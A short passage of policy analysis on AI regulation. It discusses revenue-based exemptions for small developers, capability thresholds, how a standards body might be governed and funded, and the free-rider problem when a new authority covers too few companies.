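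Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small companies by exempting them. California applies its main duties only to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with a very large amount of computing power. But a small company can also build a dangerous model, so a threshold based on a model's capabilities might eventually work better than one based on revenue. A standards body could publish its drafts, give seats to smaller developers and outside experts, and charge fees in proportion to revenue.

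For neglected work, the new authority may instead include too few companies. 李 reports that it isn't expected to evaluate Meta or most developers of open models at first. If it collected fees for research on how different companies' agents interact, those developers would get the results without paying, and the research would be less useful without their agents.
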